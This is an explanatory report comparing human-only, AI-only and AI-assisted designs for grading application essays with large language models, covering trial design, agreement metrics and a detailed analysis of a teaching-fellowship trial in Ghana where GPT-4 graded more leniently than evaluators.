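# Using large language models to grade application essays: human-only, AI-only and AI-assisted designs compared

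## Three ways to grade an application essay, and how to compare them

Many universities, fellowships, grant programmes and employers choose people partly on a few hundred words about why they want the place or what they have done so far. Some now use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for some or all of the grading. A model can grade a thousand essays in an afternoon for very little money. It is much less clear whether it picks the right people, or whether evaluators (the people who read and grade applications) do better when they can see its grade.

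Organisations usually use essays to decide whom to interview, because interviews are expensive. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a trial of AI grading at a teaching fellowship in Ghana, where evaluators read essays for tenacity, leadership potential and fit with the organisation. The fellowship also took the effort of writing as a sign of motivation, since someone with only a passing interest would not bother. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only while writing is hard.

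Evaluators grade against a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each grade. Some rubrics are analytic, with separate scores for separate qualities, and others are holistic, with one score for the whole text. In Ghana, one question asked how the organisation's three core beliefs resonated with the applicant. An answer gets a 1 if it mentions none of the beliefs, a 2 if it mentions them without saying how they resonate, and a 3 if it says how. A 4 also requires an example for at least one belief, and a 5 requires an example for each of the three. Applicants advance to the interview if their total grade across the questions reaches the cut-off.

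A language model grades from a prompt, the text that someone sends it. A grading prompt contains a description of the organisation and the task, the question and its purpose, the rubric, and then the applicant's answer. The prompts in Ghana also tell the model to check the answer against the criteria for grade 1, go on to grade 2 if the answer meets them, and stop at the last grade whose criteria it meets. The model replies with a grade and, if the prompt asks for one, a rationale, which is a written reason for the grade.

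Researchers call this zero-shot grading when the prompt includes no graded examples. Developers of older essay-scoring software, by contrast, trained it on essays that people had already scored (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). A zero-shot grader has no information about which of a programme's past applicants later did well, so if the rubric rewards the wrong things, a more capable model will just reward them more consistently.

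### The three regimes

In the human-only design, an evaluator sets the final grade without seeing any model output. In the AI-only design, the model's grade alone determines who advances. In the AI-assisted design, an evaluator sees the model's grade or recommendation before setting the final grade.

In AI-assisted grading, the evaluator sees the model's grade, either alone or with a rationale, before giving a final grade. Some designs also require the evaluator to enter an initial grade before seeing the model's. This takes time, but without it nobody can tell how much the model's grade changed the evaluator's. Entering an initial grade might also slightly affect the final one, since a person who has already written down a 2 may feel some pull to defend it.

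The AI-assisted regime can do worse than human-only or AI-only grading, even though the evaluator has both the essay and the model's opinion of it. Evaluators can override the model when it is right, or follow it into mistakes they would have avoided alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) raises the same worry about judges who receive a risk score before deciding on bail, since recommendations may not improve decisions if the judge selectively ignores them. Testing the model by itself therefore can't show which regime to use.

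### What to randomise

Suppose a programme switches to AI-only grading and hires more people than the year before. The applicants may have been stronger that year, the interviewers kinder, or the budget larger. A lottery removes these explanations. If chance alone assigns each application to a regime, the groups are alike on average before anyone grades them, in ways that researchers can measure and in ways that they can't. Any later gap between the groups is then the effect of the regime plus some luck, and the luck shrinks as the groups grow:

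effect of AI-only = average outcome in the AI-only group − average outcome in the human-only group

Both averages must include everyone in the group, with rejected applicants counted as zero for "hired". Averaging over only the interviewed applicants would lose the comparability that the lottery created, because who got an interview depended on the regime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues set out two further conditions, which carry over easily from bail hearings to essays. First, the regime must affect the downstream outcome (an interview score, a job offer, graduation) only through the decision to advance the applicant. Interviewers should therefore not know whether a machine picked an applicant, because they might score that person differently. Second, the regime for one application must not change the grading of the next (no spillover).

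Randomising applications provides hundreds of units, and each evaluator grades some essays with the model's grade and some without, so a harsh evaluator is harsh in both groups. The main weakness is spillover. An evaluator who has seen fifty model grades may start to grade unassisted essays in the model's style, which makes assisted and unassisted grading look more alike than they are. If the programme has a fixed number of places, an extra offer in one group can also mean one fewer in another.

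Researchers can instead randomise evaluators, so that some always see the model's grade and others never do. This stops habits formed with the model's grades from carrying over into unassisted grading, and shows how reliance changes as people gain experience with the tool. However, the estimates are less precise, because evaluators differ in harshness and fifty essays graded by one person provide less information than fifty graded by fifty people. With m essays per evaluator and a correlation of ρ between grades from the same evaluator, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For twenty evaluators with fifty essays each and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so their 1,000 essays give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

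Randomising whole programmes measures the widest range of effects. Applicants may write differently once they know that a machine will read their answers, and managers may move the cut-off or give staff other work. Randomising applications within one programme can't measure most of these changes because it holds them constant. However, few programmes are usually willing to take part, and they differ from each other far more than applications do. A comparison of four programmes with four others would therefore detect only a very large effect.

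### Parallel grading

In parallel grading, a person and the model both grade every application, regardless of which grade counts. Because both grades are for the same essay, differences between applicants don't affect the comparison, and researchers need a much smaller sample. They can also see which applicants the regimes would have treated differently.

D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that we can run a model on any past case, but we cannot observe how the same person would have decided the same case both with and without help. Asking evaluators for a grade before and after they see the model's grade comes close, though they may read less carefully the first time if they know the model's grade is coming.

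### Agreement and accuracy

Exact agreement is the simplest way to compare two graders:

exact agreement = number of essays with the same grade from both ÷ number of essays

It treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, and two graders who hand out mostly 3s will often match by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems, and it is the most common measure in the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed:

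κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

k is the number of possible grades, and both sums run over all pairs of grades. Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got an i from one grader and a j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if one grader's grades were shuffled at random among the essays. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two grades, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa is 1 when the two graders' grades are identical and 0 when they match no better than shuffled ones. Li and colleagues use a convention that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good.

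Many studies report correlation instead of exact agreement, which can mislead. If a model gives every essay one point more than the evaluator does, the correlation is 1 but exact agreement is zero. With a fixed cut-off, that extra point could result in many more admissions.

None of these measures shows which grader is right. That requires comparing their grades with either a trusted reference grade, such as one from a panel of experienced markers, or a later outcome. In the invented grades below, the evaluator and the model both overrate polished prose, but the reference panel does not.

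| Essay | Evaluator | Model | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The evaluator and the model match on seven of the eight essays, or 88%. Their average squared gap is 0.125, compared with 2.5 if the grades were shuffled, so kappa is 1 − 0.125/2.5 = 0.95. The model could replace the evaluator with little change in the grades. However, comparing only these two columns would not reveal that each matches the reference on just one essay. Kappa against the reference is about −0.19 for the evaluator and 0.02 for the model. If a 4 were enough to advance, the evaluator would advance essays 1, 2, 5 and 8, but only essay 8 has a reference grade of 4 or more.

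Reference grades also come from people, who can disagree with each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but accept human ratings as a benchmark. When two trained evaluators often grade the same essay differently, a model that doesn't agree perfectly with one of them may not be making mistakes.

### How much evaluators rely on the model

In the AI-assisted design, each answer can have three grades: the initial grade I, the model's grade M and the final grade F. An override is a final grade that differs from M, and a revision is one that differs from I.

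override rate = number of answers with F ≠ M ÷ number of AI-assisted answers

revision rate = number of answers with F ≠ I ÷ number of AI-assisted answers with I ≠ M

The revision rate usually leaves out answers where the evaluator and the model agreed from the start, as it does in Awuah and colleagues' study, because there was no different grade to revise towards. Some studies restrict the override rate in the same way, which can make it much higher. If an evaluator initially agrees with the model on 40 out of 100 answers and never changes a grade, the override rate is 60% over all answers but 100% over the disagreements.

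Revisions and overrides also overlap. If the evaluator starts at 2, sees a 4 and settles on 3, that is both a revision and an override. A measure of degree handles this case better:

weight on advice = (F − I) ÷ (M − I)

The evaluator who moved from 2 to 3 has a weight of (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the model's grade changed nothing, and 1 means the evaluator adopted it outright. Rearranging the formula gives the final grade as a weighted average of the initial grade and the model's grade. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, also use a weighted average to model people who combine their own judgement with recommendations.

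The measure is undefined when I equals M, because the denominator is zero. When the gap is small, a small change in the evaluator's score can produce a very large weight. On a 100-point scale, for example, an evaluator who starts at 70, sees a 71 and ends at 75 has a weight of 5. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap allows no weights between 0 and 1. The weight is negative when the evaluator moves away from the model's score. Some studies take the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, including *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments on guessing apartment prices. That version gives the same weight to an evaluator who moves one point towards the model's score and one who moves one point away from it.

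The apartment experiments also show why it is useful to record an initial answer. A final answer close to the model's may come from a person who changed their answer a lot, or from one who started close to the model's answer and ignored the advice. The researchers collected all the initial answers before telling participants anything about the model, so that knowing about it could not influence those answers.

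### Selective labels

Interview scores exist only for applicants who got an interview, so the grading that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour ran into this problem while advising a company that made small loans. Where the AI system was stricter than the loan officer, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid, but where the system was more generous, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record to check. Parallel grading of essays has the same problem. If the model would reject someone whom the evaluator advanced, the interview shows who had the better judgement. If the model would advance someone whom the evaluator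 rejected, there is no interview, and parallel grading records only the disagreement.

Suppose the model would have advanced 30 applicants whom evaluators turned down. Those applicants were never interviewed, so any estimate of how the model's choices would have performed has to allow for anywhere from none to all 30 of them passing. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the tightest limits that such data support, and the limits widen as the number of these applicants grows. A real AI-only group avoids this problem because the applicants the model chooses are interviewed.

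Randomisation also helps in a less obvious way. Let G be the share of applicants who would pass the interview if they got one. Nobody can observe G, but the lottery makes it the same on average in every group. In any group,

share of good applicants rejected = G − share who advanced and passed

Subtracting this equation for one regime from the same equation for another cancels G, the unknown total number of good applicants. If four more applicants per hundred advance and pass under AI-only grading than under the other regime, then AI-only grading rejects four fewer good applicants per hundred. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove more generally that a trial can identify the difference in error rates between two regimes without identifying either rate. "Good" here means only "would pass the interview", so any faults in the interview also affect this measure.

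### Leniency and discernment

The number of successful candidates may rise because the grader has become better at telling strong applicants from weak ones, or because the grader has let more people through. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) separate these two causes in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists. They split a decision into ranking the cases and choosing a cut-off in the ranking. Skill is the accuracy of the ranking, while the cut-off reflects how the decision-maker weighs false positives against false negatives.

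Imagine three graders who each receive 200 applicants, of whom 80 would pass the interview.

| Grader | Advanced | Passed | Failed | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Lenient | 140 | 65 | 75 | 15 |
| Discerning | 100 | 65 | 35 | 15 |

The lenient grader keeps the original grader's ranking but lowers the cut-off, while the discerning grader ranks applicants better and keeps the number of interviews at 100. Both raise the number of successful candidates from 50 to 65, so a trial that counted only job offers would score them equally. A grader who advanced everybody would score higher on that measure, with 80 successes, without distinguishing between applicants at all.

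Leniency may still be worthwhile. Replacing the original grader with the lenient one saves 15 good applicants but adds 25 failed interviews, which is an improvement if losing a good applicant is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wasting an interview. A programme with empty places and cheap interviews might accept that. The discerning grader is better than the original however the two errors are weighted.

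With random assignment, the counts alone sometimes show who ranks better. Applied to essays, Chan and colleagues' argument implies that a grader must rank applicants worse if they advance fewer applicants but produce more failed interviews, or advance more applicants but get fewer passes. But a grader with more passes and more failures, like the lenient one in the table, could rank applicants better than the original grader, worse, or equally well.

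Another check is how closely grades correlate with interview scores. Only interviewed applicants have these scores, and leaving out those with low grades tends to weaken the correlation, by different amounts if the regimes have different cut-offs. A cleaner check is to start with equally large groups of applicants, take the same number with the highest grades under each regime, such as the top 50, and count how many pass the interview. A lower cut-off then gives a regime no advantage. The number compared can't exceed the number interviewed under the stricter regime.

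## The Ghana fellowship trial: how it was set up

The trial at the teaching fellowship in Ghana randomly assigned applications to the three regimes and followed the applicants until they accepted or declined a job. It ran in July and August 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became widely available, and Awuah and colleagues reported the results in April 2025.

### The fellowship

The trial's public registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), identifies the organisation as Lead for Ghana. It sends recent graduates to teach in disadvantaged rural schools for two years. Applicants need a bachelor's degree but no teaching experience, and usually 15–20% of them get an offer. Each cohort has 50 to 150 fellows, who earn about as much as people in other entry-level jobs.

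Applicants answer six essay questions. The first four are about fit with the organisation, the fifth is about perseverance and the sixth is about leadership. There are normally 10 to 15 evaluators, who are employees or former fellows. They see a few facts relevant to eligibility, such as the applicant's degree and graduation year, but no other personal details. They grade each answer from 1 to 5, and applicants with a total of at least 18 out of 30 go on to an assessment day. In a typical year, about half of applicants reach this stage.

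The fifth question asks how the applicant overcame a challenge to achieve a non-academic goal. An answer gets a 3 if it describes a serious challenge and explains how the applicant overcame it. A 4 requires more than one such challenge, and for a 5 the applicant also "articulates what they would have done differently". Someone who describes a single challenge very well therefore still gets a 3. The rubric is fairly easy to apply, but because applicants can't see the criteria, it rewards those who guess what the organisation wants to read.

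The assessment day consists of a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Assessors score each part from 0 to 100, and candidates who average at least 50 get an offer. Essay grades no longer count at this stage. None of the assessors had graded essays in the trial, and neither they nor the candidates knew which regime each candidate had advanced under. The regime could therefore affect offers only by changing who was invited.

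The day has some weaknesses as a yardstick. The organisation schedules it at short notice on fixed dates, so many people can't come. Of the 697 applicants in the trial, 494 were invited, 247 attended, about 190 received an offer and 129 accepted. More than three quarters of those who attended passed, compared with 50–75% in a usual year. When most attendees get an offer, the number of offers depends heavily on how many people the grader invites. The trial also ends at hiring, so it can't show whether the people chosen under one regime became better teachers.

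### Assigning the applications

Lead for Ghana received about 1,030 applications. Around 143 were ineligible, and evaluators graded another 190 or so outside the trial's platform, which left 697.

Evaluators graded 328 of these with the model's help and 369 without it. A further lottery moved about half of the 369 to the AI-only regime, where the evaluator's grade was used only as data.

| Regime | Applications | What the evaluator saw | Grade that counted |
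|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 194 | The essays | The evaluator's |
| AI-only | 175 | The essays | The model's |
| AI-assisted | 328 | The essays, then the model's grades | The evaluator's final grade |

Because this lottery came after the grading, evaluators could not treat AI-only applications differently from human-only ones. It also means that all 4,182 answers have both a human grade and a model grade, and that evaluators gave 2,214 of the human grades without help. Under the original plan, evaluators would have graded only some of the AI-only applications.

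The researchers ran a separate lottery for each week's applications and estimated the effects with a regression:

yᵢ = α + β₁ · AI-onlyᵢ + β₂ · AI-assistedᵢ + Xᵢλ + γᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome for applicant i, for example 1 for an offer and 0 for no offer. Each regime variable is 1 if the applicant was in that regime and 0 otherwise, so β₁ and β₂ are differences from the human-only group. γᵢ stands for the week, so the regression compares applicants from the same round. This matters if late applicants differ from early ones. Xᵢ contains controls for the evaluator, the length of the application, the graduation year and whether the applicant had completed national service. The lottery makes these controls unnecessary for a fair comparison, but they can make the estimates more precise.

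The lottery seems to have produced comparable groups. Awuah and colleagues compare them on 33 characteristics, and only the share of native Ga or Dangme speakers differs at the 5% level (11% in the human-only group, 3% in the AI-only and 8% in the AI-assisted). Chance alone would produce about one or two such differences. The groups do not differ significantly in a joint test of all the characteristics (p = 0.52). Much of the background data covers only about three quarters of applicants, because the organisation changed its privacy policy during the trial.

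The groups are large enough to detect big effects only. For two groups with offer rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

and a study needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Suppose that 20% of human-only applicants get an offer. AI-only grading would then have to raise the offer rate by about 13 percentage points, and AI-assisted grading by about 11. An increase from 20% to 25% would be very welcome to most recruiters, but the trial would miss it nearly three times in four. If assistance has no statistically significant effect on offers, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

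Every evaluator could get both assisted and unassisted applications, so seeing the model's grades on some could also have affected how they graded the others (spillover). If a dozen people shared the work equally, each read nearly sixty applications of about 2,200 words, enough to pick up the model's grading patterns or start reacting against them. The trial can't measure this because it had no group of evaluators who worked without the model's grades.

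### What the evaluators saw

For the trial, the researchers moved the grading to Qualtrics, a survey platform that can record how long people spend on each screen. The screens came in this order:

1. The evaluator checks that the applicant is eligible.
2. The evaluator learns whether the model will help with this application.
3. The evaluator reads a question, the answer and the rubric, and has to enter an initial grade.
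4. For assisted applications only, a new screen repeats the answer and the rubric and adds the model's grade. For half of the assisted applications it also gives the model's rationale. The evaluator then has to enter a final grade, which may be the same as before.
5. The evaluator moves on to the next question.

Evaluators therefore knew before reading an application whether they would get help with it. This is realistic, since people who use such a tool at work would know too. But it may have led evaluators to read less carefully at first, making the initial grade a slightly worse measure of what they would have decided alone. The researchers anticipated this and planned to check whether initial grades differed between assisted and unassisted applications. Because a lottery decided which applications got help, any such difference is an effect of expecting or receiving it.

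The model's help can also affect an evaluator's initial grades because of the order of the screens. An evaluator with an assisted application sees the model's grade for the first answer before reading the second. By the sixth answer, the evaluator has seen five of the model's grades for the same applicant. Someone who has just learned that the model tends to give higher grades might give the next answer a higher initial grade, which would make the later revisions look smaller. The initial grade for the first question is less affected, though the evaluator may remember the model's grades from earlier applications.

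Evaluators also knew about the lottery that moved unassisted applications to the AI-only regime. A grade they gave without help had about an even chance of not counting, while a grade they gave with help always counted. If this made them care less about unassisted applications, the human-only grades would be worse than in an ordinary year, and both of the other regimes would look better by comparison. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the initial grade when they had no help, which is some evidence against this. However, all the grading took place under the trial's rules, so there is no way to tell whether they would have worked harder if every grade had counted.

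A more important limitation is that evaluators had to enter an initial grade for every answer, and no group saw the model's grade before doing so. The trial therefore tests only one kind of assistance, in which the model gives a second opinion. Evaluators might follow the model more if they saw its grade before forming their own view, which could make their grades better or worse. The procedure also adds a screen to every assisted answer, so assistance could save time only if evaluators rushed their first reading. A tool that showed the model's grade from the start might well be faster.

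Evaluators also had no way to learn how good the model's advice was, because the assessment day usually takes place about a month after applications close, when they have already done most or all of their grading. They could compare the model's grades with the rubric and their own opinion, but not with how applicants later performed.

A second evaluator graded 101 of the applications, about 15%, with the model's help only if the first evaluator had it. The breakdown of these grades covers only 576 answers, from 96 applications. The second grades did not affect who advanced. They were collected to measure how often two people agree, as a benchmark for how often a person and the model agree. Some of the pairs come from assisted applications, where both evaluators had seen the model's grades for earlier answers, which might have brought their own grades a little closer together.

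### The model and its prompt

The grader was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time but far weaker than the models of late 2026. The researchers used it zero-shot, with no graded examples in the prompt.

The researchers instructed the model to act as an expert recruiter who is "very attentive to details" and to reply in three parts. First it lists its reasoning step by step, citing specific facts in the answer. Then it gives a grade, followed by a rationale that explains the grade and why the answer did not deserve one point less or more. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the reasoning can influence the grade but the rationale, which some evaluators received, can't. After about 200 applications, the researchers made what they describe as a small modification to the format of the explanation.

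Each question has its own prompt containing only the answer to that question, so the model grades the fifth answer without access to the other five. A human evaluator reads all six, and a strong start may raise the grades they give the later answers. This halo effect, as psychologists call it, could be one reason the two sets of grades differ, and it is unrelated to how well either the model or the evaluator understands an essay.

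The model also used a longer rubric than the organisation's own. Evaluators receive training on what the criteria mean in practice, and the researchers wanted to give the model something equivalent. They showed GPT-4 some examples, asked it what distinguished each grade, and added its answers to the rubric. For the question about an excellent education, the original criteria for a 3 are a clear definition and a way of providing such an education to students. The longer version adds relevant personal experience, adaptability, enthusiasm, clear communication and some critical thinking. The demands rise with the grade, largely through stronger adjectives. Communication should be "adequate" for a 2, "clear" for a 3, "excellent" for a 4 and "exceptional" for a 5.

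These additions make the comparison harder to interpret. If the model selects better candidates than the evaluators do, the longer rubric may be part of the reason. The trial did not test evaluators with the longer rubric or the model with the original one. The additions also put more weight on clear, well-organised writing, which ChatGPT was making much easier for applicants to produce.

The prompts also contain a few slips. The model can't literally work its way up from grade 1, because a good answer doesn't meet that grade's criteria, which describe failures such as not describing a challenge at all. The prompt for the leadership question mistakenly gives the purpose of the perseverance question, which is to measure how well the candidate sustains commitment over time. GPT-4 probably interpreted the prompts as the researchers intended, but if the errors affected its grades, they more likely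 made them worse than better. The AI-only regime in this trial is one model with one set of prompts, and Awuah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what the best grading algorithm would be.

### The registration and the paper

Researchers register trials so that readers can check whether they chose their main outcome before or after seeing the results. The Ghana team registered theirs on 4 July 2023, the day before it began, and last updated the entry in January 2024, about five months after it ended. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry differs from the paper in several ways:

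| | Registration | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Four, with separate groups for assistance with and without a rationale | Three, with the assisted groups pooled |
| Essay grades | 1 to 6, with an average of at least 3 to advance | 1 to 5, with a total of at least 18 to advance |
| Second evaluator | Up to 20% of assisted applications | About 15% of all applications |
| Who gets an offer | The highest scorers, up to the number of places | Everyone who averages at least 50 out of 100 |
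| Main outcome for applicants | Assessment scores of the top k candidates in each group | Offers and hires per applicant |

The change to the grading scale is minor, because a total of 18 over six questions is an average of 3. The rule for offers matters more, because with a fixed number of places, extra offers in the AI-only group could have left fewer for the other groups and exaggerated the gap between them. Under the paper's rule, the organisation leaves places empty if too few candidates reach the standard.

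The registration lists a pooled comparison of any assistance with human-only grading, as well as a separate comparison for each kind of assistance. Pooling makes sense with so few applicants. Each assisted group has only about 164, so an effect in one group on its own would have to be about 13 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected as an effect of 11 points in the pooled groups. But the pooled average could hide opposite effects, such as a grade with a rationale helping and a grade alone doing harm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends comparing three groups much like those in the Ghana trial: people working alone, people who see a prediction without a rationale, and people who see one with a rationale linked to evidence. The Ghana paper compares how often evaluators overrode the model under each kind of assistance,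 but it doesn't report the offer rates separately.

The registration lists three primary outcomes: grading time, agreement with the model, and the quality of the top k candidates in each group, as measured on the assessment day. The researchers left k open because they didn't know how many people would apply, but used k = 20 as an illustration. With 20 candidates per group, they expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.38 points in the average assessment score, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.42 among the previous year's 137 candidates. The registered outcomes do not include offers or hires.

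There is still a good argument for using offers per applicant, which counts everyone who applied and is closer to what the organisation cares about. The registered measure would leave out everyone who was invited but couldn't come.

However, counting offers per applicant also rewards leniency, which the registered top-k measure avoids. The researchers applied the same cut-off of 18 to all three regimes, without any guarantee that the model would be as strict as the evaluators. A grader who gives half a point more per answer adds three points to the total, which is enough to advance someone the evaluators would have put at 15. GPT-4 turned out to be considerably more generous. Setting a separate cut-off for each regime, so that all three invited the same share of applicants, would have made offers per applicant a much better measure of who picks the right people. The paper does report offers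 among the top 50, 30 and 10 candidates in each regime. This is closer to the registered plan, although it still counts offers and doesn't use the assessment scores.

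## The Ghana trial: what happened when the model decided

Applicants in the AI-only group were nearly twice as likely to get an offer as those in the human-only group. Most of the increase came from inviting more people to the assessment day. The evidence that the model also ranked applicants better than the evaluators did is much weaker.

### How often the graders agreed

The model and the evaluators gave the same grade to 36% of the 4,182 answers. Awuah and colleagues report that the model's grade was higher for 56% and lower for 8%. The model's average grade was 3.70, compared with 2.99 for the evaluators' initial grades. Over six questions, that gap adds up to more than four points, which is large relative to the cut-off of 18.

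Two evaluators who graded the same answer agreed more often, but only 44% of the time. Chance accounts for much of this agreement. If we shuffled the grades at random among the answers, the model and an evaluator would still match on about 27% of answers, and two evaluators on about 29%.

The published breakdowns give a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.37 between the model and an evaluator, and 0.52 between two evaluators. Both are below the 0.61 that counts as good agreement. The model's kappa is lower mostly because it gave higher grades than the evaluators did. Correlation, which ignores a constant gap between two graders, is about 0.47 between the model and an evaluator and 0.52 between two evaluators, so the model ordered the answers almost as an evaluator would.

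Agreement between the model and the evaluators was highest for the leadership question, at 47%. Shuffling the grades would still produce 38% agreement, because the model gave a 4 to 82% of the answers and the evaluators gave a 4 to 43%.

Agreement was lowest, at 26%, for the question about the organisation's core beliefs. Evaluators gave 37% of these answers a 1, the rubric's score for mentioning none of the beliefs, while the model gave a 1 to only 6%. The evaluators were fairly consistent about this. When one of two evaluators gave a 1, the other did too about 64% of the time. The model had the full text of the beliefs in its prompt. Perhaps evaluators expected applicants to name the beliefs, while the model accepted vague references to them.

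The researchers also ran GPT-4 a second time on the same answers, and its grade changed in about 21% of cases. If these changes are independent, about three quarters of applications would get at least one different grade on a second run. Most totals were well above the cut-off of 18, so few decisions would change, but the outcome for an applicant near it could depend on the run. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported a similar problem in commercial recruitment software, which scored identical CVs differently across attempts.

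Awuah and colleagues contrast GPT-4's 21% with the 56% of answers on which two evaluators disagreed. But running one model twice is more like asking one evaluator to grade the same answer twice, which the trial didn't do. A closer parallel to two evaluators is two different models, and the researchers tested three newer ones on the same answers:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
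|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.70 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| Grade differs from GPT-4's | – | 37% | 41% | 59% |
| Grade changes on a second run | 21% | 15% | 6% | 27% |

GPT-4 and Gemini disagreed with each other slightly more often than two evaluators did. Gemini was nearly as strict as the evaluators. Its average total would be about 18.4, compared with 22.2 for GPT-4, so an AI-only regime built on Gemini would probably have invited far fewer people than one built on GPT-4. OpenAI's models have been generous outside Ghana too. In *Humans vs GPTs*, Lippens gave people and three GPT models the same hiring task and found that the models tended to select more candidates.

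### Offers and hires

| Outcome | Human-only (194 applicants) | AI-only (175 applicants) | Estimated effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 115 (59.3%) | 162 (92.6%) | +29.5 (4.0) |
| Attended the assessment day | 55 (28.4%) | 84 (48.0%) | +18.4 (5.0) |
| Got an offer | 40 (20.6%) | 68 (38.9%) | +17.4 (4.7) |
| Hired | 29 (14.9%) | 46 (26.3%) | +10.9 (4.3) |

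The estimates come from the regression with controls. Without the controls, they are slightly larger, at 18.3 points for offers and 11.3 for hires. None of these effects is likely to be due to chance.

The effect on hiring is 73% of the human-only rate, and this became the trial's headline number. In VoxDev's *How should development economists think about the future of AI?* (2025), an article based on a podcast interview, co-author David Yanagizawa-Drott puts the improvement at about 70%. The article doesn't mention that the model also advanced many more applicants. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 19.3 percentage points, or 17% to 130% of the human-only rate.

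### How much of the gain was leniency

An applicant has to get through three steps to receive an offer:

offer rate = share advanced × attendance among those advanced × offers among attendees

Human-only: 0.593 × 0.478 × 0.727 = 0.206

AI-only: 0.926 × 0.519 × 0.810 = 0.389

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step gets a share of the gain that doesn't depend on the order in which we consider them:

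ln(0.389 ÷ 0.206) = 0.446 + 0.081 + 0.107 = 0.634

About 70% of the gain comes from advancing more people, 13% from higher attendance and 17% from a higher offer rate among attendees.

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. Adjusted for the week of application, attendance among those advanced was 3.8 points higher under AI-only grading (standard error 6.1), and the offer rate among attendees was 8.4 points higher (standard error 7.5). The lottery also does not ensure that the groups in these comparisons are alike, because the comparisons leave out the people each grading method rejected.

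Over the last two steps combined, 42% of the people the model advanced got an offer, compared with 35% of those the evaluators advanced. The standard error of this gap is about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because inviting people from further down a ranking should bring in weaker candidates on average. The model advanced over 50% more people than the evaluators did, with no visible drop in quality.

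That could be because the model ranks well, or because the evaluators' cut-off wasn't keeping out weak candidates. The lottery lets us check the second explanation. Out of every 100 applicants in the AI-only group, evaluators would have advanced about 59, and similar applicants in the human-only group received 20.6 offers. The AI-only group received 38.9, so at least 18 offers must have gone to the 41 people evaluators would have rejected. That is a rate of 45% or more, compared with 35% among the people evaluators would have advanced.

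The applicants the evaluators rejected seem to have done at least as well as those they chose. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so the rejected applicants may in fact have been weaker. Still, there is no sign that the evaluators were sparing the organisation bad interviews.

With a cut-off of 18, the model rejected only 13 of its 175 applicants, so AI-only grading was close to no grading. If the organisation had invited everyone in this group, the offer rate would have been at least 38.9%, and 46.3% if all 13 had come and passed. The trial therefore can't show that AI-only grading was better than inviting everybody. The results are about equally good evidence for keeping the evaluators and lowering the cut-off as for fully automated screening, although Awuah and co-authors present them as evidence for the latter in another abstract of the study.

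### Whether the model ranked applicants better

Awuah and colleagues address the leniency problem by comparing only the applicants with the highest totals in each regime. They count people who didn't attend as not getting an offer.

| Applicants compared | Offer rate, human-only | AI-only difference in points (standard error) | Sample across all three regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 31.9% | +17.4 (8.3) | 221 |
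| Top 30 | 31.2% | +25.4 (11.4) | 125 |
| Top 10 | 33.3% | +37.5 (16.4) | 63 |

All three differences are significant at the 5% level, but they aren't independent, because the top 10 are also in the top 30 and the top 50.

Higher grades go with higher offer rates in the AI-only group but not in the human-only group. In the human-only group, the offer rate is about the same for the top 10, the top 30 and the top 50, and slightly lower than the 35% for everyone the evaluators advanced. In the AI-only group, the rate is about 71% for the top 10, 57% for the top 30 and 49% for the top 50, compared with 42% for everyone the model advanced, which is the kind of pattern a grader who ranks people well should produce.

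Ties complicate the comparison. Totals are whole numbers, so many applicants have the same one, and the researchers kept everyone who tied for a place. Without ties, the top 10 from three regimes would be 30 people, but the sample has 63. The paper doesn't report how many came from each regime. A regime with more ties includes people from further down its ranking, which should count against it. That regime is probably AI-only, since the model's totals vary less than the evaluators' (standard deviations of 3.4 and 4.1). Ties may therefore have made the model look worse. Breaking them at random many times and averaging the results would be better.

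The groups also differ in size, but this puts the model at only a very slight disadvantage, because fifty people are 26% of the human-only group and 29% of the AI-only group.

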